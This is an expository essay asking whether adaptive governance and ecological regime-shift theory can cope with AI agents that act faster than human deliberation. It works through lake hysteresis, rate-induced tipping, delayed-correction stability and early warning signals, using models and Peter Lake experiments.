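# Whether adaptive governance and regime-shift theory can handle systems that act faster than people deliberate

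## What the theories say about learning and change, and what they assume about time

Adaptive governance is a way of managing systems that nobody fully understands. People monitor the system, discuss what they find and revise the rules. The approach grew out of work on fisheries, forests and rivers. Regime-shift theory, which comes from ecology, explains why a lake or a fish stock can absorb pressure for years and then change quickly into a state that is hard to leave. Sustainability transition theory is about how whole sectors, such as electricity supply, replace their technologies and habits. Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to borrow from these theories. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (2025), for instance, favours spreading decisions over many overlapping institutions, because such arrangements adapt better under uncertainty.

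In most of the systems behind these theories, people have time to deliberate. A river agency might revise its management plan every few years, after several seasons of measurements and a round of meetings. A software agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task on its own, can take thousands of steps in an hour. Whether ideas from river management are useful for software agents depends on which parts of them need slow human discussion, and on what "fast" means.

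### Adaptive management and adaptive governance

The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues developed adaptive management in the 1970s. They were unhappy with environmental impact statements, which listed a project's possible effects at length but were not updated as the project went on. In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, Holling (1978) proposed that managers of development projects, fisheries and pest control treat each policy as an experiment. They design the policy both to achieve a goal, such as protecting a forest, and to settle something they are unsure of. Then they monitor the outcome and change the policy. In *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, Holling and Sundstrom (2015) describe these experiments as "safe to fail", meaning that managers should be able to learn from a wrong guess without wrecking the forest.

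*Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of Holling's book by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), gives a sample calendar in which one round of this process takes a year. A programme manager receives the assignment on 1 January and picks a core group of about four people, who meet in the middle of the month. Some fifteen specialists join them for two or three days in February to define the problem and sketch a computer model. They spend three days in April trying out options on the model, and five days in September adding fieldwork results and comparing policies. The remaining months are for explaining the results to administrators and interested groups, and the decision-maker receives the final report on 31 December.

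That year contains only ten or eleven workshop days. The longest gap, from April to September, gives specialists time to do research. Much of the slowness therefore comes from the ecosystem and the data, and comparatively little from the talking. IIASA also describes a successful case that took a single five-day workshop in 1974, at the Austrian village of Obergurgl, where resort development conflicted with farming. Adaptive management therefore never had one natural speed, although even the quick version took days.

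Holling's method works best where somebody has the authority to run the experiment, and often nobody does. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, chose "governance" over "management" because control is difficult and the people involved differ in values, interests and power. Adaptive governance is this wider arrangement of public and private bodies, rules and networks. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #3 Adaptive governance* (2016) defines it mainly as connecting people and institutions at several levels of organisation so that they can look after an ecosystem even when the unexpected happens.

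Dietz and colleagues set out five requirements:

- trustworthy information, on the same scale as the decisions it serves;
- ways of dealing with conflict;
- ways of getting people to follow the rules;
- infrastructure, which includes research and institutions as well as roads and radios;
- readiness for change, since some of what people now believe about the system is probably wrong.

Dietz and colleagues' main recommendation for meeting these requirements is "analytic deliberation", a structured discussion among scientists, resource users and the interested public that draws on analysis of the key facts. Their example is a 1994 American regulation on disinfectant by-products in water. The negotiators reached an interim consensus that included an agreement to collect new information and reconsider the rule based on it. Dietz and colleagues also recommend several layers of institutions, with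 some redundancy, and a mixture of institutional types such as markets, hierarchies and community self-government.

Two fisheries in Maine show why Dietz and colleagues put so much weight on discussion. Lobster fishers strongly influenced the state's lobster rules and followed them. The rules for inshore groundfish were imposed from above and relied on models that the fishers did not believe, and compliance was fairly low. The contrast is only suggestive. Dietz and colleagues think the lobster rules prevented a collapse but probably did not cause the later boom in catches. Still, people who help make a rule are more likely to follow it, so time spent reaching agreement may save time on enforcement.

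Folke and colleagues (2005), in *Adaptive Governance of Social-Ecological Systems*, concentrate on the social side of this, especially during crises. In the cases they review, key individuals provide leadership and trust, and networks form among people with different kinds of knowledge. "Bridging organisations", which connect groups that otherwise have little contact, seem to make it easier to work together and settle disputes. A crisis can open a window of opportunity, a short period in which reforms that powerful interests or habit had blocked become possible. People can use this window only if networks and trust exist before it opens.

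### Learning within the rules and learning that changes them

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied organisations, distinguished single-loop learning, in which people correct their actions within existing rules, from double-loop learning, in which they revise the rules and goals themselves. *How Multilevel Societal Learning Processes Facilitate Transformative Change* (Pahl-Wostl, Becker and colleagues, 2013) uses a later refinement with three loops. For example, raising a dike after a flood is single-loop learning. Asking whether higher dikes reduce damage at all, given that people then build houses behind them, is double-loop learning in this scheme, because it revisits an assumption about cause and effect. Triple-loop learning begins when a society gives up the underlying belief that its task is to keep water out of the landscape and starts returning land to the river.

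The loops differ in how many people have to take part. In lecture slides, Pahl-Wostl describes single-loop learning as leaving established institutions unquestioned, with at most some reinterpretation by one party. Double-loop learning involves reinterpretation by many parties, and triple-loop learning changes the institutions or creates new ones. Pahl-Wostl and colleagues add that the higher loops need informal settings, where people can experiment and rethink, and that the results last only if they become part of formal policy. In the three European river basins they studied, the capacity to adapt grew over decades, and disastrous floods created the opportunities for change.

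### Regime shifts

Learning from mistakes works if people can recover from them, and regime-shift theory is about cases where they may not. A regime shift is a large, lasting change from one self-maintaining state to another. Shallow lakes are the standard example. Plants on the bottom of a clear lake hold the sediment down and take up nutrients, which keeps the water clear enough for light to reach them. Sewage and fertiliser add phosphorus, and for years little seems to happen. When the inflow passes a certain level, called a threshold, algae cloud the water and the plants die from lack of light. Wind and fish then stir up the bare sediment, which releases more phosphorus and feeds more algae, so the murky state maintains itself.

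A simple equation of a kind that ecologists use for lakes captures this:

dP/dt = L − P + P⁸/(1 + P⁸)

P is the phosphorus in the water and L is the inflow from the land. The term −P stands for losses, and the last term stands for phosphorus returning from the sediment, which is close to zero in a clean lake and rises steeply as P approaches 1. The units make all the constants equal to 1, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not describe a particular lake. Suppose L rises slowly from zero. The lake stays clear until L reaches about 0.66, and then P climbs from about 0.77 to about 1.64. Lowering L to 0.6 or even 0.5 changes little, although the lake was clear at both levels while L was rising. The lake becomes clear again only when L falls below about 0.39.

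This dependence on the path is called hysteresis, and it is why undoing the cause does not undo the shift. The cod off eastern Canada may be an example. Holling and Sundstrom report only a weak sign of recovery since 1992, even with fishing banned, though a failed recovery can have several causes. Thresholds make errors harder to correct for a manager who learns by trial and error, because a correction that would have worked before the threshold was crossed may be far too small afterward.

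Hysteresis can also make a damaged system as hard to change as a healthy one. Chaffin, Garmestani and colleagues (2016) use the term "transformative governance" for deliberate efforts to push a degraded system over a threshold into a state that people prefer.

### Fast and slow processes together

Holling and his colleagues also had a theory of timing. In their adaptive cycle, a system passes through growth, conservation (when it becomes dense, efficient and rigid), release (a sudden collapse, such as a fire or a bankruptcy) and reorganisation. A panarchy is a set of these cycles nested inside one another and running at different speeds. Holling and Sundstrom describe cycles in a northern forest that range from those of needles, on a scale of centimetres and days, to those of whole forests, on a scale of hundreds of kilometres and millennia. Small, quick cycles can set off changes in large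 ones, and the large ones supply what the small ones need to recover, such as the seeds that survive a fire.

In this scheme the slow variables determine how much disturbance the system can take. IIASA used forest fires as an example in 1979. Thick bark protects large conifers from ordinary fires, but decades of fire prevention let brush and deciduous trees grow between them, and fires then became hot enough to kill the conifers. Although a fire lasts days and the brush takes decades to grow, a manager who wants to save the conifers has to attend to the brush.

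Transition theory arranges speeds and scales in a similar way for technologies. It distinguishes niches, which are protected spaces where new technologies can develop before they can compete; the socio-technical regime, which is the established technologies, rules, firms and habits that keep a sector on its course; and the landscape, which is the background of conditions such as wars, prices and demographic trends that nobody in the sector controls. A transition happens when pressure from the landscape weakens the regime while a niche has a replacement ready, and past transitions have often taken decades. "Regime" means something different in ecology, where a lake's regime is a physical state that feedbacks maintain and that can exist without people. A socio-technical regime consists largely of people's rules, investments and routines, which they can in principle decide to change.

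### Which steps need people to meet and agree

Several steps in these theories could run at machine speed without loss. Instruments can monitor a river continuously, and computers already ran the models in Holling's workshops. Some enforcement can also follow a schedule that people agreed beforehand. Dietz and colleagues recommend modest penalties for a first offence and heavier ones for repeat offences. With such a schedule, people don't have to debate how much to punish each time.

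Other steps lose their point if nobody deliberates. Defining the problem is one. In IIASA's calendar, the core group drafts a definition in January but withholds it in February so that the larger workshop can work one out from the beginning. The organisers do this because people who helped to build a model feel more committed to it. Weighing values is another such step. Someone has to decide how much timber income a rare species is worth, and measuring the forest can't settle that. Trust is perhaps the hardest to hurry. Dietz and colleagues count frequent face-to-face communication among the conditions that make governance easier, partly because it lets people see how others react to distrust. The higher learning loops require many parties to reinterpret their institutions, which takes at least as long as it takes them to talk.

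These authors did consider speed. In 2003, Dietz and colleagues, who are proponents of adaptive governance, wrote that governance is easier when resources, populations, technology and economic conditions change at a moderate rate, and that long-lived local institutions often fail when change is rapid. This limits where the theory applies. Panarchy was about the relation between fast and slow variables from the start.

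In *Governing complexity*, a perspective article written at the end of a decade-long project, the ecologists and legal scholars Cosens, Ruhl and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that new forms of adaptive governance are appearing in many places but "are not yet doing so rapidly enough" to match environmental change. These arrangements arise ad hoc, often run into legal barriers, and do not always serve the public good. Cosens and colleagues argue from case studies and do not measure the gap, so their evidence better supports the claim that governance lags behind environmental change than any claim about how far.

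Some of the remedies Cosens and colleagues propose could shorten the wait before action. They want governments to set goals, pay for experiments and take firmer central leadership as the rate, risk and scale of a problem grow. They want courts to spend less effort reviewing plans in advance and more on checking progress during implementation. But they also want long-term study areas and a new kind of scientist trained within them, and these will take years to deliver anything. They also won't give up legitimacy for speed, and they define legitimacy to include transparency, accountability, access to decisions, and the democratic processes of deliberation and voting.

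The charge does hold in a narrower form, because these authors leave out systems that make consequential choices of their own, one after another, faster than any meeting could consider them. By rapid change they mean change over seasons, years or decades, and their answer is for institutions to learn faster. Panarchy does include processes that run over days, but no manager in that literature tries to deliberate about each needle or insect.

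### Two kinds of speed

Action speed is how quickly a system takes individual consequential steps, which is different from its rate of change, or how quickly its capabilities or typical behaviour alter. An anti-lock brake acts many times a second but behaves the same way for the life of the car, so a standards committee can take years over it without doing harm. Industrial fishing is the opposite case. Boats go out and come back at a human pace, but large predatory fish typically declined by 80% within 15 years of the industry's arrival, according to an estimate that Dietz and colleagues quote. AI agents act quickly, and their capabilities can also change within months.

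Response lag is the time from the start of a problem to an effective correction:

response lag = time to detect + time to decide + time for the decision to work

Deliberation is only the middle part of the lag, after noticing the problem and before the system recovers. Even if a society decides in an afternoon, the lag is long if nobody noticed the problem for a year or if a lake needs a decade to clear.

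Shortening the decision lag helps more at the slower of the two speeds. Suppose people cut the time a decision takes from a year, as on IIASA's calendar, to five days, as at the Obergurgl workshop. That may be enough for a technology whose capabilities change every few months, because the technology will still be roughly the same when the decision arrives. But an agent that takes one step a second completes 432,000 steps in five days. Most of those may be harmless, and people can reverse many of the others afterwards. The danger lies in the steps that cross a threshold, where, as with the lake, a late correction has to be much larger than an early one. People can't plausibly speed up meetings enough to decide before the agent takes such a step.

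People can get ahead of a system that acts faster than they deliberate by making decisions in advance. In a two-level arrangement, they deliberate slowly to set goals and limits, and an official or a mechanism acts quickly within them. The environmental literature already contains examples, although their purpose was economic efficiency rather than speed. Under the American sulphur dioxide programme that Dietz and colleagues discuss, public authorities limited emissions and firms traded allowances under that limit. Trades did not need a public meeting, and the programme did well on both environmental results and cost.

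The same authors also describe where such schemes fail. A trading rule protects only what it covers, so a quota for one fish leaves the other species in the net unprotected. The schemes work less well where monitoring is difficult, and one thing that separated the successes from the failures was how predictable the stocks and flows were. The need for predictability is what makes AI a difficult case. A fixed limit can contain a system that acts very fast, provided that the limit stays sensible for at least as long as people need to revise it. Sulphur dioxide did not change between reviews, but a technology can gain new abilities in that time. When it does, the slow level of the arrangement, where people revise the limit, also comes under time pressure and falls behind, which legal scholars call the pacing problem.

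## Mathematical models of slow adaptation to fast change

Mathematical models can make the pacing problem more precise by showing when slow adaptation is still good enough. Most come from climate science and ecology. They leave out people's reasons, votes and disagreements, and reduce an institution to one or two numbers, usually how fast it adapts or how late it acts.

### Thresholds, noise and speed

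*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes regime shifts caused by crossing a threshold from those caused by noise and those caused by speed. The lake described earlier turned murky because the phosphorus inflow crossed a threshold. At a lower inflow of 0.5, where both the clear and the murky state are possible, noise such as a violent storm could push the lake from one state to the other without any change in the inflow. In a rate-induced transition, conditions change faster than the system can adapt, though it would have survived the same change at a slower pace. Ashwin and colleagues produced all three kinds of shift in one simple model of the global climate.

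Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* that forests dying of drought may be undergoing a rate-induced transition. Droughts have worsened over decades, and the resident trees are dying before hardier species can arrive. If the droughts had worsened over centuries, drought-resistant trees would probably have had time to spread. Vasconcelos and colleagues admit that nobody has explicitly tested this explanation in forests.

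In the simplest result from Ashwin and colleagues, a system's resting point moves at a steady speed. The system trails behind it by a distance equal to that speed divided by the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances. If the distance grows too large, the system stops following the resting point for good, so there is a limit on how fast the resting point can move, as well as any threshold on the level that conditions can reach.

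Recovery from small disturbances gives too high an estimate of this speed limit. In one worked example, the pull toward the resting point weakens with distance, and the highest safe speed is only a quarter of that estimate. A system that starts out behind tolerates even less. By analogy, how quickly a regulator makes routine updates may be a poor guide to how it would cope with rules that are badly out of date.

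### A system that adapts at a fixed rate

Vasconcelos and colleagues built a model that makes adaptation explicit. It has two equations:

dx/dt = −x² + 1 − (E − ε)²

dε/dt = α(E − ε)

Here x is the health of the system, such as the abundance of coral on a reef. E stands for outside conditions, and ε for the conditions that the system is suited to. For a regulator, E might be what AI systems can do, and ε the capabilities its rules are designed for. In the second equation, ε moves toward E, faster when the gap is wider, and α sets the overall rate.

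When the gap is zero, x settles at 1. As the gap widens, the healthy level of x falls to √(1 − gap²), and smaller shocks can push x past the point of recovery. Once the gap exceeds 1, x has no healthy level.

Suppose E rises at a steady rate r. This widens the gap by r a year, while adaptation narrows it by α times its size, so the two balance when the gap is r/α. Under sustained change, therefore, the healthy state survives if r is below α and vanishes if r is above it. This condition does not depend on E, so the system can tolerate any value of E as long as E rises to it slowly enough.

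If α is 0.5 per year and r is 0.3, the gap settles at 0.6 and x at 0.8, so the system is worse off but stable. If r is 0.6 instead, the gap rises toward 1.2 and passes 1 after about 3.6 years. Either doubling α to 1 or halving r would bring the gap back to 0.6 and make the system safe again.

Failure takes longer than 3.6 years, though. In a numerical solution with x starting at 1, x is still about 0.46 when the healthy state vanishes at 3.6 years, and it passes the point of no return only after about 7.5 years. The system recovers if E stops rising after six and a half years, but not if E stops rising after seven. Between the second year and the fifth, x falls by roughly 0.2 every year, so an observer who saw only x would notice no change in the decline at 3.6 years.

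The model leaves out two things that matter for governance. E is external, so regulators can't slow the technology down and developers can't react to the rules. The model also keeps α constant, although real institutions can hire staff or change their procedures.

Fast change alone is also harmless in this model. If E rises by less than 1 in total, a healthy system survives even if the rise is instantaneous. Change is dangerous only when it is both large and fast. "Fast" here refers to the rate of change, and the model does not include action speed.

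However, AI capabilities may not rise at a steady rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not consider exponential growth, but their second equation can be solved for it. If E grows exponentially at rate g, the gap settles at a fixed share of E, g/(g + α). Faster adaptation reduces that share, but because E grows without limit, the gap eventually passes 1 for any fixed α. If E doubles every year, g is about 0.69, and with an α of 0.5 the gap passes 1 when E reaches about 1.7. Adapting ten times as fast raises that value of E to about 8.2, which E reaches only two and a quarter years later.

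How worrying this is depends on how harm relates to how far the rules are behind. Harm may depend on the number of doublings they are behind. In that case, the logarithm of E is the right measure, exponential growth counts as steady growth, and the system is safe if g is below α (with the gap measured in the model's own units). Which measure suits AI rules is an empirical question.

### Systems that depend on one another to adapt

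Reefs recover partly because larvae drift in from other reefs. In a second version of the model, Vasconcelos and colleagues connect many systems as nodes in a network, where each node's rate of adaptation depends on how many neighbours it has and how healthy they are. They ran this version on a ten-node example and on 30 simulated networks of 1,000 nodes. The nodes with the fewest links tip first because they adapt most slowly. Their collapse then slows the adaptation of the well-connected nodes, which tip later.

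The average rate of adaptation in these networks was 1, and a single system with that rate would survive any rate of change r below 1. The large networks were already at the edge of collapse when r was about 0.475, because some of their nodes adapt more slowly than average. A node with half the usual number of links adapts at half the usual rate, so change that the average node could tolerate can be too fast for it.

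If regulators learn from each other in this way, a small agency with few contacts would fall behind first, and its failure would weaken the agencies that relied on it. That would be an argument for the bridging organisations that writers on adaptive governance recommend. But the model assumes that links can only help. Where links also pass on shocks, well-connected nodes might tip sooner, according to the paper.

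They also apply the idea to AI, writing that its development outpaces regulators and society's adaptation "by many orders of magnitude" and that the resulting transition could do far more harm than good. This is conjecture, as they measure neither speed. The figure is also hard to reconcile with their model, which is about rates of change. AI capabilities change over months and rules over years, a difference of perhaps one order of magnitude. Only the speed at which AI systems act differs from the speed of human deliberation by many orders of magnitude, and E does not represent action speed.

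### Correction that arrives late

Adaptation in the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues is slow but never late, since ε begins to move as soon as a gap opens. Real institutions usually do nothing until they have noticed a problem and agreed on a response. A simple equation for this is:

dx/dt = ax(t) − kx(t − τ)

Now x is the size of a problem, measured from the level people are content with. Left alone, it grows at rate a. People push back with strength k, but they respond to the problem as it was a time τ ago, where τ is the total response lag.

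If the correction rate k is smaller than the growth rate a, the correction never catches up with the growth. If k is much larger than a, the correction overshoots because it is sized for a problem that has since shrunk. People then correct the overshoot, again too late, and the swings grow. Values of k between these extremes may work, but only if aτ, the growth rate times the delay, is below 1.

The proof starts at the boundary between swings that die out and swings that grow, where the swing has constant size, x = cos ωt. Substituting this into the equation gives k cos ωτ = a and k sin ωτ = ω, and dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(aτ). Between zero and 90 degrees, the tangent of an angle is larger than the angle in radians, so a solution in that range requires aτ < 1. The values of k that stabilize the system then lie between a and a/cos ωτ. As aτ approaches 1, ωτ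 shrinks to zero and the upper limit falls to a, which is the lower limit.

Something that grows at rate a doubles every (ln 2)/a, so the lag must be shorter than about 1.44 (1/ln 2) doubling times.

Consider a hypothetical kind of fraud by AI agents that doubles every four months. The authorities would have about 5.8 months to detect it, decide what to do and make the decision work. Even below that limit, a longer lag leaves less room for error in the strength of the correction:

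| Response lag | k must be more than | k must be less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | the growth rate | 8.4 times the growth rate |
| 3 months | the growth rate | 2.4 times the growth rate |
| 5 months | the growth rate | 1.2 times the growth rate |
| 6 months | no value works | no value works |

With a lag of five months, the authorities would have to get the strength of their response right to within about 20%, and they are unlikely to know the growth rate that precisely. With a lag of six months, no response helps, however strong. A stronger correction can't replace an earlier one because the extra strength goes into correcting the wrong amount.

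Authorities can compensate for the lag by forecasting how large the problem will be when their measure takes effect and sizing the measure to match. If the forecast is good, the equation becomes dx/dt = (a − k)x, and the problem shrinks for any k above a. But errors in the forecast grow with the problem. If the lag is a year, which is three doublings in this example, an error in estimating the problem's present size is eight times as large by the time the measure takes effect. A forecast also can't account for new tactics invented during the lag.

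The bound comes from algebra rather than data about regulators, and it applies to corrections that people keep adjusting to the size of the problem. It does not apply to a lasting fix. If the fraud depends on one software flaw and developers repair it everywhere, growth stops however late the repair comes, although after a year the fraud is already eight times its initial size.

Ecological models that represent human behavior more realistically also produce swings. Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand (2022) review many such models in *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*. In some forest models, people care about conservation only when the forest is nearly gone, so they cut heavily until then, stop while it grows back, and start again. The forest risks collapse at each low point. A stronger reaction to scarcity can make this worse.

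Faster learning has mixed effects in the models that Farahbakhsh and colleagues review. It tends to destabilise systems in which people harvest a resource. When people cause a harm such as greenhouse gas emissions, faster learning usually reduces the harm in the short term, although several models of polluted lakes are exceptions. In many of these models, "learning" means copying whoever seems to be doing better at the moment, rather than the forecasting that would cancel a delay. People who copy one another faster may make the same mistake together. This counts against the assumption that institutions only need to learn faster.

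### Institutions that get stuck

Slow adaptation can also keep a system in a bad state after people have had time to respond. *Path-dependent institutions drive alternative stable states in conservation* (Tekwa, Fenichel and colleagues, 2019) models fishery managers who gradually change the share of the stock that boats catch, in whichever direction raises the net benefit to society. When fishing is costly relative to its benefits, the most profitable catch is smaller than the largest sustainable one. Boats can take that catch by fishing a large stock lightly or a small stock heavily, and both states are stable when managers adapt slowly. If managers slightly reduce the share caught from a depleted stock, the fish recover and the catch rises above its most profitable level. The managers then see the net benefit fall and return to heavy fishing. They could escape by cutting the share fast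 enough to keep pace with the recovering stock.

Tekwa and colleagues tested this on records of 217 fisheries between 1961 and 2009. Their model explained 29% of the variation in average harvest rates. When they removed the overharvested state from the model to represent fast institutions, it explained none of the variation. But a cruder statistical model, which used one average for fisheries that began with heavy fishing and another for the rest, explained 27%. Most of the explanatory power therefore comes from knowing whether a fishery began with heavy fishing. The theory predicts this, but a lasting difference between the two groups could produce the same pattern.

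The evidence about institutional speed is also indirect. Tekwa and colleagues inferred that speed from how much each stock changed from year to year compared with its harvest rate, rather than by timing decisions.

Of the 35 fisheries where the model predicted the strongest trap, 11 overharvested persistently and only one moved from overharvesting to conservation. In that fishery, the South African stock of Patagonian toothfish, harvest rates fell after political pressure and the start of a large protected area in 1996. Relatively fast management did not always prevent overharvesting. Orange roughy off New Zealand grow so slowly that their managers were fast by comparison, but that fishery still went from light fishing to overharvesting after marketing campaigns and mistaken estimates of the fish's growth rate.

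Tekwa and colleagues conclude, fairly hopefully, that a short, intense effort to cut harvests can sustain itself afterwards. An institution that is usually slow may therefore need to be fast only occasionally. This fits the claim in the adaptive governance literature that crises open brief windows for reform, but it depends on the conserved state staying stable once people reach it. That stability is more likely in a fish stock than in a technology that keeps changing.

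### How long a threshold can be overshot

The numerical example above, in which the system could still recover three years after its healthy state had vanished, is a case of safe overshoot. Ritchie (2017) derived a general rule for it in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, and Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied the rule to global warming. In words, the system is safe if:

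relative overshoot < 16 × (recovery time ÷ time above the threshold)²

The relative overshoot is how far the driver goes past the threshold, divided by the distance between the threshold and the level the driver finally returns to. The recovery time is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at that level. Doubling the time above the threshold cuts the permissible overshoot to a quarter.

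A large, short overshoot can therefore be safer than a small, long one. Ritchie and colleagues show this with a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, assuming a threshold of 4°C of warming. The circulation collapses when warming exceeds the threshold by 1°C and takes about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. It weakens sharply but then recovers when warming exceeds the threshold by 2°C and settles within 1,150 years.

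The same warming path can destroy one system and leave another intact, depending partly on how quickly each responds. In one set of models, if warming peaks at 5°C and returns to 1.5°C within 120 years, the slow-responding ice cap survives but the fast-responding Amazon forest dies. If warming peaks at 3.5°C and takes 350 years to come down, the ice cap has time to melt, but the forest survives because it never reaches its threshold.

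Under this rule, the safe time above a threshold is proportional to the system's recovery time, so fast systems leave little time to respond. If the relative overshoot is 1, a system that recovers in ten years can safely stay above its threshold for just under 40 years, which is long enough for extensive deliberation, while one that recovers in ten minutes has less than 40 minutes. Environmental institutions may owe some of their successes to the slowness of the systems they manage, which leaves time to correct mistakes.

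The rule is also limited to cases where the driver changes slowly and the overshoot is small. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) reports that for large overshoots the safe time shrinks faster than the inverse-square law predicts. Ritchie and colleagues used very simple models, took their thresholds from earlier estimates and treated each part of the climate separately, although one part may push another over its threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for a system that drives another, in which safety depends on how strongly the two are coupled and how much their speeds differ. This rule covers influence in one direction only.

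Someone must also be able to bring the driver back down. Ritchie and colleagues concede that available technology may be unable to reverse warming fast enough, and widely copied software may be even harder to withdraw. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), another scientist worried that readers would take the finding as permission to delay climate action for a century. Such a delay would be a serious mistake when the response lag is long, because the lag uses up part of the safe time before any correction begins.

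### Measuring an institution

In these models, adaptation has to be faster than sustained change, a continually adjusted correction has to arrive within 1.44 doubling times unless people can forecast well, and an overshoot has to end within a time that depends on the system's own speed. Determining whether a particular regulator meets these conditions requires measured values, and very few exist for institutions.

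Estimation is easier for physical systems. Ritchie and colleagues describe how to estimate a recovery time from how closely each measurement in a series resembles the one before. Estimating α for a regulator would require placing a technology's capabilities and the assumptions behind the regulator's rules on a single scale, then tracking the gap between them for years. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that even for better-studied systems, the data are often missing or cover only a few cases, and that there are no general statistical methods for estimating the parameters of models with abrupt transitions. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also list getting suitable data among the main difficulties, but they think that models with poor numerical accuracy can still help people compare interventions.

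The response lag is the most promising quantity to measure because it can be calculated from dates. With decent records, an investigator can establish when a problem began, when somebody noticed it, when the authorities decided and when the decision took effect. An early warning signal could shorten the interval between the first two dates. A signal that came before the problem began would help more, because it would provide the forecast that a late correction needs.

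## Whether warning signals come early enough to act on

The best-known early warning signals depend on critical slowing down. As a system nears a threshold, the forces that pull it back to its resting point weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. People can therefore look for signs of a threshold without knowing where it lies, by watching how quickly the system recovers from ordinary disturbances such as a week of bad weather.

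### Critical slowing down

Suppose somebody measures the algae in a lake every day, and x is how far a reading is from normal. A simple model is:

x(tomorrow) = φ · x(today) + new disturbance

Here φ is the autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the next. If φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance is left after one day and a tenth after a little over three days. If φ is 0.9, the disturbance takes almost a week to fall by half and 22 days to fall to a tenth. New disturbances then add to what is left of old ones, which raises the variance. In this model the variance of x equals the variance of the daily disturbances divided by 1 − φ², so it is about four times as large when φ is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. Analysts usually calculate autocorrelation and variance over a moving window, such as the last 50 readings, and look for an upward trend.

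The slowing can come very late. In the lake equation given earlier, the clear state vanishes at a phosphorus inflow of about 0.66. The recovery time is 1 unit in a clean lake, 1.1 at an inflow of 0.5, 1.4 at 0.6 and 2.9 at 0.65. It doesn't double until the inflow has gone more than 96% of the way to the threshold. If the inflow rose steadily to the threshold over 20 years, the recovery time would double only about eight months before the clear state vanished. The slowing would show up earlier in a lake with a gentler feedback.

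### How much warning simulated ecosystems give

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, asked whether warning signals leave time to act. They modelled a lake in which large fish eat small fish and small fish eat the young of the large ones, so either kind can dominate. Angling removes the large fish, and shoreline development removes the fallen trees where their young can hide. Either change can tip the lake toward the small fish. In the model, the warning signals rose sharply only once that shift had begun.

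Whether a warning comes too late depends on the cause of the shift. Managers can stop angling quickly, but they can only restore a shoreline gradually. *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (Environmental Research Web, 2009), a news article about the study, reports that cutting angling could prevent a permanent change even ten years into the shift, while shoreline restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the shift started. Biggs and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a critical indicator level at which managers should act, because by the time a large rise is visible it is often too late.

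*Turning back from the brink* (2010), the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the study, calls trial-and-error approaches that wait for evidence of harm "ill-advised" in such systems. This is a serious criticism of adaptive management from an institute that promotes adaptive governance. Holling wanted experiments that were safe to fail, but an experiment may not be safe if its harm becomes visible only after the shift has started.

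Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, compared how much warning managers need with how much they get. Their model follows phosphorus through soil, lake water and sediment, with values estimated for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. They ran the model until the lake tipped, then reran it with managers intervening a number of years earlier. Slow managers did nothing for ten years and then took 50 years to halve the phosphorus input. Fast managers began at once and ended the input within two years.

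When the phosphorus came from factory pipes, even the slow managers prevented the shift if they had 30 years' notice. When it came from farmland, the fast managers needed at least 35 years and the slow ones at least 70, because fertilised soil goes on leaking phosphorus long after farmers stop adding it. The two best of six indicators gave reliable warning up to 40 years ahead for the pipes, but only up to five years ahead for the farmland. ("Reliable" here means a low score on a scale that counts a late warning five times as heavily as a premature one. The weighting is arbitrary, though Contamin and Ellison say that other weights would give the same overall pattern.)

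In the farmland case, faster deliberation would not have been enough. Even managers who decided instantly and cut the input to zero in two years would have needed seven times as much warning as the indicators gave. Most of the response lag was the time the decision took to work, because institutions cannot make the soil respond faster. For the pipes, the 40 years of warning was enough even with a decade of delay.

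Both studies are simulations of slow lakes, so their figures in years do not apply to other systems. But in those systems too, a warning is useful if it leaves more time than the whole response lag.

### Experiments at Peter Lake

Ecologists have also deliberately caused a regime shift in a real lake. Peter Lake and Paul Lake in northern Michigan were once a single lake, and an earthen dike now separates them. Researchers change Peter Lake and leave Paul Lake alone as a reference, so they can rule out weather and other shared influences.

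In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tried to shift a lake's food web from dominance by small plankton-eating fish to dominance by largemouth bass. The lake had 39 adult bass in 2008, and they added 42 more in three batches over that summer and the next. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were nearly 1,300 young ones. To track the algae, the researchers measured chlorophyll, their green pigment, in daily samples and with floating sensors that took a reading every five minutes. Each day they calculated the warning indicators over the previous 28 days and compared the results with those from a second lake.

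In the manipulated lake, the variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and the rate of recovery fell close to zero for several weeks in both summers. Carpenter and colleagues count this as more than a year of warning, measured back from the end of the transition in August 2010, when the food web came to resemble the reference lake's. But the food web was already reorganising by the summer of 2009, which fits Biggs and colleagues' finding that indicators rise once a shift is under way. Nobody tried to stop the shift, so the experiment could not show whether the warning was early enough to be useful.

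Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they created ideal conditions. They changed the lake slowly compared with how often they sampled it and how fast plankton respond, and they had a second lake for comparison. They add that the warning signals may fail when something forces a system across its threshold too fast.

A team led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia tested whether people could act on a warning of an algal bloom. On 1 June 2015, the team began adding nitrogen and phosphorus to Peter Lake every day to cause a bloom, and it stopped on 29 June because the indicators had given a warning (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019, *Time scale of resilience loss*). The University of Virginia (2017) reports that the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom and that stopping the nutrients reversed the bloom. Algae in Peter Lake soon fell to about the level in an unfertilised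 lake, while a third lake, which the team kept fertilising, developed a large bloom.

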